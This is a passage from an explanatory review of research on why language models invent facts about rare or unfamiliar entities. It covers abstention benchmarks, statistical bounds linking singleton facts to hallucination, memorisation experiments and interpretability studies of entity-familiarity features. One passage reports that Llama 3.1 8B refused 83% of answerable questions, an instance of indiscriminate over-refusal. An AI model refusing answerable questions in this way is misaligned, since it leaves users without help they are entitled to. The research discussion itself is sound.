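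Where a model often abstained on invented names, it usually did so on rare ones too. Most abstentions on both kinds of name were expressions of doubt, requests for context or suggestions of another name, in similar proportions. When models abstained on common names, they more often treated the thing as real but replied that the question didn't apply to it, for example because a concept has no particular date. This difference probably helps to explain the weaker correlation.

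The correlation does not show that models abstain equally often on rare and invented names. It could be high even if every model abstained half as often on rare names as on invented ones. The 64 combinations also come from only eight models, so they are not independent. Finally, the comparison covers only abstentions. A model that answers a question about a rare entity may be right, so the fabrication rate for invented names cannot be applied directly to rare ones.

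A model can also have a low rate for invented names because it abstains indiscriminately. The three models that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. In the test by Bang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 83% of questions that could be answered from Wikipedia.

### The frontier in late 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. The latest figures for current models come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2025 version. The published "hallucination rate" is still a guess rate.

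The lowest guess rate on version 1.1 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. When these models don't answer correctly, they nearly always abstain or give a partly correct answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses far more readily. At maximum effort on version 1.1, it answers 79% of questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the page. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. That is about 57% of the 21% it does not get right. Allowing for rounding, this guess rate is between 51% and 63%.

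Fable's wrong-answer rate is low, at 12%, and its high guess rate applies to a small set of questions that are presumably among the hardest in the test. A weaker model's guess rate covers many more questions, including easier ones. Guess rates are therefore hard to compare between models that know different amounts. A 4% guess rate still guarantees a low wrong-answer rate, because a model that gives wrong answers to 4% of the questions it fails can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions.

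A model can also have a low guess rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest guess rate on the version 1.1 page, at 8%. The net score has a related weakness, since a model that abstained on every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues noted that a score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in their 2025 comparison, where the best net score was only 4.8.

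Fable's net score of 67 on a harder set of questions is therefore a very large improvement, and much of it comes from knowing more. Fable's guess rate is lower than GPT-5's 81% at high effort in the 2025 version, but the larger change is that Fable has far fewer questions left to guess at (21% of the total, against 61% for GPT-5).

These results cannot show whether current models invent more about rare entities. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert should be able to answer, and tested candidates on existing models to make sure they were hard enough. They grouped the questions by subject area, not by popularity. A question can be hard because it is about something obscure or because it asks for a small detail about something famous. One of their examples asks which type of error a particular command produces in JavaScript, one of the most widely used programming languages.

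The closest recent evidence is the BeQu experiment by Giordano and Razniewski. GPT-5.4's recall was much lower for less popular entities, but its precision hardly changed. For that model, in an open-ended task, rarity seems mostly to have reduced how much it knew or stated.

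## Why do rare facts produce errors even when the training data are correct?

Language models copy some errors from false statements in their training text. But even a model trained only on true statements would make mistakes about rare facts, because a fact may be missing from the text or appear too seldom for the model to retain it. Researchers have studied the first problem mainly through mathematics and the second mainly by training models on invented facts.

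The mathematics concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts these with systematic facts. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if its training text never compared the two, but it cannot infer a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday from general knowledge.

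### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose a training set contains 20 statements of people's birthdays. Eight give Albert Einstein's, five give Marie Curie's and three give Charles Darwin's. The other four are about four different people, each mentioned only once. How likely is the next birthday statement from the same source to be about someone new?

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next statement will be about someone not yet mentioned. It equals the share of statements about people who appear exactly once, which here is four in 20, or 20%. The reason is that we can remove one of the 20 statements at random and treat it as the next to arrive. The other 19 won't mention the same person if we removed one of those four statements, which happens 20% of the time.

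Statisticians call the probability of meeting something new the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it is very rough with 20 statements but accurate with millions, because its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of statements. The estimate measures the total probability of the missing people, not their number, so the 20% could be spread over thousands of people whom the source rarely mentions, as one would expect in a long tail.

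The singleton rate is the share of statements that are singletons. In this example it is 20%, even though four of the seven people (57%) appear only once, because the rate divides by the number of statements rather than the number of people.

### Why calibration leads to errors

Kalai and Vempala's result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of the model's output as it does of real text.

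Some true birthdays are missing from the training text but still appear in real text. A model cannot distinguish them from false birthdays, so any group of equally probable statements that contains them will also contain about 364 false dates for each one. If the model is calibrated, it gives the group the same total probability that the group has in real text. Nearly all of that total goes to false statements because they far outnumber the true ones. Across all groups, false statements get about as much probability as the missing mass, which is the probability that real text gives to the true birthdays missing from training. The singleton rate estimates this mass.

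The simplest version of the bound holds with at least 99% probability, where n is the number of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The third term is negligible for facts such as full citations, because there are far more plausible false citations than real ones. But for birthdays it is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so this version of the bound is nearly useless.

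Pretraining tends to produce calibration because it rewards accurate prediction. If a model gave its more probable answers too much probability overall, scaling all those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, and training makes such improvements. In OpenAI's tests, the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the version after reinforcement learning was less so. This is only indirect evidence for the theorem's assumption, since choosing among four options is different from assigning probabilities to whole statements.

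### From judging answers to generating them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. Its proof connects generating an answer to judging whether a proposed answer is valid. The article, published in *Nature*, revises *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

The judging task uses a mixture of examples, half of them valid answers from the training distribution and half random errors. Any language model can do this task if someone reads off the probability it gives to each answer. For a birthday, which has 364 possible wrong dates, the rule is to accept an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/364 and to reject it otherwise. The proof then considers the two kinds of mistake:

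1. The model accepts a false date. It must have given that date a probability above 1/364, but the date makes up only half of 1/364 of the test examples for that person. The false date therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when generating as to its error rate when judging.
2. The model rejects a true date. If the model is calibrated, its low-probability answers have about as much probability in total as they have in real text. Very little of that can belong to true dates, since each has at most 1/364, so the rest belongs to false ones. Again, the effect on generation is about twice the effect on judging.

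Together these give the general bound:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the threshold, so the rule rejects every date. It correctly rejects all the random errors but also rejects all the valid answers, so its judging error rate is 50%. The generation error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks one of 365 dates at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

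For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. In their illustrative example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. If 1,000 birthday questions follow the same proportions as the training statements, about 200 will concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data, and guessing would get perhaps one of those right.

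The full theorem subtracts some correction terms. With N training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (possible errors) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

If a model is perfectly calibrated and the singleton rate is 20%, this guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million examples, 18.0% with 100 million and 19.3% with 10 billion. For birthdays, the second term is only about half a percentage point, so the theorem is much more informative about them than the 2023 version was.

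Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate. Such a model would memorize every birthday in its training text, including those that appear only once. The errors in the theorem therefore concern people whose birthdays are absent from the training text, and the singletons are used to estimate how often such people come up.

### Abstention and other objections

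The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* rules out only a model that is both calibrated and free of these errors. The later paper, in the 2025 version published by OpenAI, explicitly rejects the broader claim that all language models must hallucinate. It describes a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because it abstains far more often than real text does. Post-training can reduce calibration and teach a model to abstain, although the usual ways of grading models reward guessing.

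Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not by itself remove the problem. The theorem already covers such text, and a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the text does. Where real text would state a date, the model usually will too, whether or not it has learned the correct one.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by being miscalibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. In the 2023 framework, every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data contain only facts. They prove that, conversely, a model that innovates will also hallucinate with high probability. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing new statements, for example by repeating its training text or abstaining.

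One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which needs fewer assumptions, becomes uninformative as the corpus grows. Das and Srivastava removed this dependence on corpus size and showed that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates. More data can still reduce the missing mass, and so the number of questions on which the model has to guess.

Both proofs assume that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but many rare facts are partly predictable. For example, a model could guess the language of an obscure Brazilian novel fairly reliably. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models may hallucinate less where such patterns exist, and give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day. The proofs therefore apply better to dates and names than to facts that can often be guessed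 from an entity's type or country.

The other simplifications probably make the bound too low. The researchers assume error-free training text and, in the 2023 version, at most one fact per document and no prompts. False statements in the training text and unusual questions should add errors.

Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to think that many facts appear only once, even in text collected from the whole web. Developers remove duplicate documents, and in many long-tailed distributions the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Kalai and Vempala suggest obscure details in the notes of public meetings as an example of such facts.

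Invented citations are harder to explain. Kalai and Vempala expect few published works to appear only once in the training data, because even an uncited paper tends to be on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. They conclude that the statistical argument does not imply that models must invent references, and they suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. Their expectation seems right for well-known papers but less certain for the least-cited ones, which Zhong and colleagues hardly found at all in a large open corpus. If the models they tested were trained on similar data, some of the models' errors would come from facts missing from that data.

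### Testing the link between singletons and errors

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each training set had 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. The models then produced new records, and any that matched no true record counted as a hallucination.

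As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased in these models as the singleton rate rose.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

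They also tried to reduce hallucination without changing the singleton rate, by repeating some of the training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. The same late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition helped GPT-2 only when it came at the start of training, where it reduced hallucination by 8–10%.

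Even the 40% reduction might not help someone who asks about a rare person. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write freely, so a model could lower its measured rate by writing more often about the people in the repeated examples. When they asked for particular facts in a separate test, the T5 model's error rate dipped and then settled at about its earlier level, while the error rate of a model trained without repetition kept falling.

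The experiments support the predicted direction, but they used small models and facts in a regular format, which the language models learned in fine-tuning instead of pretraining. The journal version lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, so the experiments were not an especially adversarial check of their theory.

### How many exposures a fact needs

The statistical argument holds even for a model with perfect memory, which real models lack. For example, the training text might never give one minor sculptor's birthday, give a second's once, and give a third's 500 times. A model with perfect memory would have to guess only the first birthday, but a real model will probably get the second wrong too. A larger model or more repetition might fix the second error, but neither can supply the first birthday, because the text does not contain it.

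Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can retain. They trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Because these details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information the models had stored. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 300 universities takes about 8.2 bits, and a person's details, excluding the name, take 47.6 bits in total.

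The models stored about two bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words, and about one bit when it presented each fact 100 times. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of nearly four million invented people after 1,000 exposures to each, but fewer than two million after 100. The two-bit figure held across a wide range of model sizes and several designs.

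*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found a similar range in models with 360 million parameters whose pretraining text included invented facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

Accuracy seems to rise more slowly in studies of natural text, such as the document counts by Kandpal and colleagues. One likely reason is that a document can mention an entity without stating the fact in question. Only about a third of the documents they sampled contained the answer, so 300 relevant documents might mean only about 100 exposures to the fact.

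Other text in the training data also interferes with learning facts, and it affects rare facts more than frequent ones. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much "junk" text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did with 100 exposures and no junk. With 1,000 exposures and the same proportion of junk, the loss relative to that baseline was only a factor of 1.3.

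Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. This suggests that models can learn which sources to give more capacity, and might do so for pages that carry Wikipedia's address.

### Is there enough room for the tail?

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. If so, the largest current models should have room for many obscure facts, and their errors on these facts would arise mainly because the facts appear too few times in training.

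*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata. The same review puts capacity at between two and about 3.6 bits per parameter, a range too narrow to explain why one estimate is more than 100 times the other. The two estimates cover different collections of facts, and a natural corpus repeats facts unevenly. It is therefore still quite uncertain how much capacity a model would need to store rare facts.

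Memory also has theoretical limits that repetition cannot overcome. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) analyses a simple memory, a d × d grid of numbers that maps each of p inputs to its own output. The largest number of pairs it can store satisfies p × ln p = d²/2, so a grid of a million numbers can store about 46,000 pairs. This exact formula does not apply to language models, which have many layers, but the analysis illustrates how a memory can have a sharp limit that depends on its size.

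Factual recall probably depends on both model size and how often a topic appears in the training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines the two in a single formula. This fits the earlier finding that better models have improved on moderately obscure entities but still fail on the most obscure papers.

### Learning and forgetting during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) examined how a single exposure to a passage affects a model. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about 120 invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of sentences about those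 subjects.

Each exposure raised the probability a little, but the probability then fell as the model trained on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly. The model lost about the same share of its original gain with each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure.

Chang and colleagues infer that there is a learnability threshold, an interval between exposures beyond which a model does not learn a fact. Suppose the gain from one exposure takes 10,000 steps to disappear. If a fact recurs every 1,000 steps, the gains will accumulate until the fact becomes the model's most probable answer. If it recurs every 20,000 steps, each gain will disappear before the next exposure, however long training continues.

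This would explain why models fail on rare facts they have seen several times. But Chang and colleagues estimated the threshold by extending the forgetting curves, and did not train a model long enough to observe it. They also measured probabilities without checking what answers the models would generate.

The seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the one-billion-parameter model, but later checkpoints of the same model gained no more than earlier ones. Models forgot facts faster when they read identical copies of a passage than when they read paraphrases. Rewriting documents about rare entities may therefore be more effective than duplicating them, which complicates Miao and Kearns's case for repeating examples.

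Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models from the start of training on invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which universities were common. Their performance then plateaued before they began to learn facts about particular people. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

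Making some people much more common than others in the training data shortened the plateau, because the model could use the common ones to learn how to look up facts. But it also slowed the learning of facts about the rarest people. The best balance depended on the length of training, and starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later gave better results. Popular entities may therefore help a model learn about rare ones early on, even though they later take up a disproportionate share of the training.

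Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, the models were roughly calibrated in how they spread probability over the possible answers. Once they began to learn facts about the people in the data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about everyone else. They were less confident about these unseen people than about those in the data, but still far more confident than they should have been. Learning real facts can therefore make a model more confident in its guesses about unseen people without making those guesses more accurate.

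## What happens inside a model asked about a rare entity?

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Researchers study storage and recall by testing a model on the same fact in several ways. They study abstention by reading the numbers a model computes as it processes a question, and changing some of them to see how the reply changes.

### Storage and recall

WikiProfile, the benchmark in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot produce. It covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. The paper illustrates the method with the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

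The researchers test whether a model has stored a fact, which they call encoding, by giving the model the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear (typically about 100 words) and asking it to continue. A second test replaces the last sentence of the passage with a question. A model passes a test if more than half of its eight attempts are right, and a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test.

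For recall, the model has to pass four questions without seeing a passage. Two are direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two are reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The researchers tested 13 models with and without reasoning before the answer. They never allowed reasoning in the encoding tests, because a model might use it to work out an answer it had not stored.

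GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly 26–34%. For Gemini-3-Pro, encoding depended only slightly on popularity. It had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited fifth, compared with 84.6% from the most visited. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 21.4 percentage points to 12.5.

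The table converts these percentages into counts per 100 facts.

| Gemini-3-Pro, per 100 facts | Least popular fifth | Most popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoded and recalled directly | 59.8 | 84.2 |
| Encoded and recalled only after reasoning | 19.0 | 11.2 |
| Encoded but not recalled | 15.7 | 4.1 |

If Gemini-3-Pro had stored all the rare facts but recalled them at the same rate, its direct recall would have risen only from about 60% to 63%.

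Small models still fit the older view that models fail on rare facts because they lack the capacity or the exposure to store them. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts tested at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. As the Gemma models grew, recall failures made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

### Is the test for storage too generous?

A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four recall tests to count as recalling it. This difference alone can produce a small gap between popular and rare facts in encoding and a large one in recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any single test about a popular fact and an 80% chance for a rare one, and that the tests are independent. It would pass at least one encoding test for 99% of popular facts and 96% of rare ones, a gap of three points, but all four recall tests for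 only 66% of popular facts and 41% of rare ones, a gap of 25 points.

The real tests are correlated, because a model that can answer one wording of a question can probably answer the other, so the effect should be smaller than in this example. GPT-5 also recalled only 83% of its encoded facts on the direct questions alone, so the reverse questions do not explain the whole shortfall. Still, the 21-point gap probably overstates how much more popularity affects recall than storage.

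The passage may also help a model guess. A hundred words about a minor politician could narrow down the politician's birthplace. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and one of their results suggests that the encoding tests detect stored knowledge. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that it had not encoded. However, the same gap could appear if the "encoded" facts were simply easier to guess. A stricter check would use passages about events after a model's training cutoff, where every correct completion must be an inference or a guess.

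Even the rarest facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training data. The results therefore apply to moderately obscure facts, but may not apply to the least-cited research papers, which hardly appear in open training corpora.

Zhong and colleagues turned their authorship task into a multiple-choice test for those papers. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title and four lists of authors, the true one and three naming other teams of the same size from the same field. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o could name almost none of the authors unaided, but it chose the right list about 84% of the time (79% on a scale where random guessing scores zero).

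Zhong and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly reflect failed retrieval rather than missing knowledge. I am more cautious about the least-cited papers, because a model can often choose the right team without having stored the paper's author list. For example, it may have learned from other papers to associate one of the names with the topic.

GPT-4o was also given two harder versions of the test. In one, each wrong list shared all but one of its names with the true list, and GPT-4o did about as well as before. However, it may have been able to find the true list by comparing the options, because the true list overlaps most with the others if the swaps fall on different authors. In the other version, a real collaborator of the first author replaced one of the names, and GPT-4o's score fell but stayed far above chance. This suggests that general associations between people and topics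 explain part of the original score, but that GPT-4o had also stored something more specific about many of the papers.

### How reasoning helps recall

It is less clear why reasoning should help a model name the place where a band first played than why it should help with a mathematical proof. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this by testing three models with reasoning on and off, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which involve a single step.

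With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on the harder set, the share of questions answered correctly at least once nearly doubled. Accuracy on a single attempt also rose, which suggests that the models weren't merely guessing more widely. In the WikiProfile study, reasoning also made models more consistent, whereas wider guessing would make them less consistent.

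Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Each additional token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on the harder set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the easier one. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On the harder set, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

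Real reasoning did better still, because it often brings up related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning off. The model again named Birendra. Across both sets of questions, these short lists of facts recovered most of the benefit that reasoning gave over many attempts.

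The related facts can be false, though. On the harder set, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, and 26% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions tend to produce errors in both the reasoning and the answer, which explains some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. A model probably has fewer true facts to draw on for a rare entity, so reasoning may be riskier there. In WikiProfile, however, reasoning raised Gemini-3-Pro's overall recall of rare facts by 20 points, compared with 11 for popular facts.

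*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Whether a model attempts an answer seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at every layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks such a list down into a few components, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features are active only for one recognisable kind of text.

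In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown for all four kinds of entity. In the smaller model, one feature was active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another was active for an invented player, Wilson Brown, and a nonexistent film, *20 Angry Men*. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

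Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect abstention by changing their strength while the chat version of the model processed a question, a technique called steering. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it abstain on a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced abstention and could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

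The researchers had found these features in the base model, which was not trained to abstain. Post-training therefore seems to have connected abstention to a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads, which move information between token positions, carry an entity's attributes to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced these heads' attention to the entity's name, even when the model knew the entity. If the feature activates by mistake, it could therefore both encourage abstention and make a stored fact harder to retrieve.

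### Abstention as the default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, appears to decline to answer by default, and recognising a name switches this default off. Interpretability researchers found this by tracing which features influenced one another as the model answered particular questions.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The chat format itself activated a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed both groups, and the model answered "Basketball".

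Steering mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model abstain about Jordan. Most of the changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

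Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", presumably because such sentences nearly always continue with the name of a sport.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A circuit that responds to familiar names can fail when a model recognises a person's name but cannot recall the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

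Several known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model abstained. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off abstention, and the model then produced a plausible paper from the right field. This is a single example, but it gives a fairly specific explanation of how a fabrication can arise.

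Under this explanation, a model gives a false answer only if it tries to answer and fails to recall the fact. If names become familiar at a lower level of popularity than individual facts become recallable, false answers should be most common for entities of intermediate popularity. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Entity | Model tries to answer | Wrong when it tries | False answers per 100 questions | False answers if it never abstained |
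|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 10% | 90% | 9 | 90 |
| Middling | 80% | 50% | 40 | 50 |
| Famous | 99% | 5% | 5 | 5 |

False answers peak at moderately rare entities only if the model often abstains on obscure names. If it never abstains, false answers become more common as entities become rarer.

GPT-4's results on *Head-to-Tail* partly fit this picture. Its wrong-answer rate rose as names became more familiar but did not fall again for the most popular ("head") entities, perhaps because many questions about them were still hard. The rate could peak within the head group, among entities popular enough for the model to recognise but not famous enough for it to recall their less-known details.

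### Does familiarity come before facts?

The prediction assumes that a model learns to recognise a name long before it can reliably recall facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found strong evidence for this in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, including athletes and cities.

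Brzezinka measured how concentrated the models' activations were just before they began to answer. In every model, including the smallest, this measure ranked a randomly chosen famous name as more familiar than a randomly chosen invented one at least 95% of the time. It separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well, so the odd look of the invented names does not fully explain the result.

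Accuracy depended far more on size. From smallest to largest, the four models correctly described 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes in all five attempts. The grading was strict, and some answers failed partly because they reached a length limit. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Even by that standard, the smallest model could not describe most of the famous athletes, although it could distinguish them from invented ones.

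The models hardly ever used this information to abstain. An audit of 2,520 answers about athletes found only two refusals and one hedged reply, although two thirds of the answers concerned obscure or invented people. The familiarity measure also poorly predicted which answers about famous athletes were right.

The authorship experiments suggest something similar. The gap between how well GPT-4o recognised a paper's authors and how well it listed them was widest at intermediate citation counts. For the most cited papers, the model could often list the authors unaided.

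### Errors that look like recall

If familiar names lead to a distinct kind of fabrication, those errors should look different inside the model from guesses about unfamiliar names. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,293 sentences for a model to complete, such as one about the city where Barack Obama was born. A model might wrongly answer "Chicago" because Obama's name often appears near that city's. For an unfamiliar person, it might name any large city.

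Cheang and colleagues separated these two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. They counted an error as "associated" with the subject if blocking changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, and as "unassociated" otherwise. This threshold is fairly high, since some correct answers must fall below it too.

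The results below are for Llama 3 8B, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the lowest group and 29% in the highest. The model's internal activity during these errors looked much like its activity during correct recall. Methods that try to detect errors from this activity did reasonably well on unassociated errors but were often close to chance on associated ones.

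Cheang and colleagues trained the model to abstain when it would make one kind of error, while still giving the answers it had right. It abstained in 82% of test cases for unassociated errors but only 33% for associated ones. If a single model achieved both rates at every level of popularity, its false answers would fall from 95 to about 18 per 100 questions in the lowest group, and from 48 to about 16 in the highest. Fabrication would then be almost as common for popular subjects as for obscure ones. This is a rough extrapolation, because the two rates come from separate training runs and may vary with popularity.

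### From familiarity to abstention

A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covers a wider range of popularity. It used 1,200 real Polish people and cities, divided into ten levels by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. In the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model, the internal measure of familiarity rose with popularity across the whole range. In Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 14B, the measure separated real names from invented ones but varied little with the popularity of the real ones.

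Exposure to Polish text probably explains much of this difference. Two of the other models, from the PLLuM family, started as general models and were then further pretrained on Polish. The correlation between familiarity and popularity rose after this training, from 0.10 to 0.28 for one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 for the other.

Gemma was the only one of the four models in the main behavioural test that ever abstained. The largest Bielik model always answered, and its accuracy rose from 6% for the least popular tenth of entities to 68% for the most popular tenth. It therefore gave false answers most often about the least popular entities, as the explanation predicts for such a model.

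In a smaller test on athletes, Gemma abstained on 24% of famous names, 81% of obscure real ones and 64% of invented ones. Brzezinka then steered the model along a direction in its activations that separated famous names from the rest. Steering far enough towards "unfamiliar" made Gemma abstain on every famous athlete, while steering towards "familiar" made it never abstain and fluently invent biographies instead. Random changes of the same size to the activations only produced garbled text.

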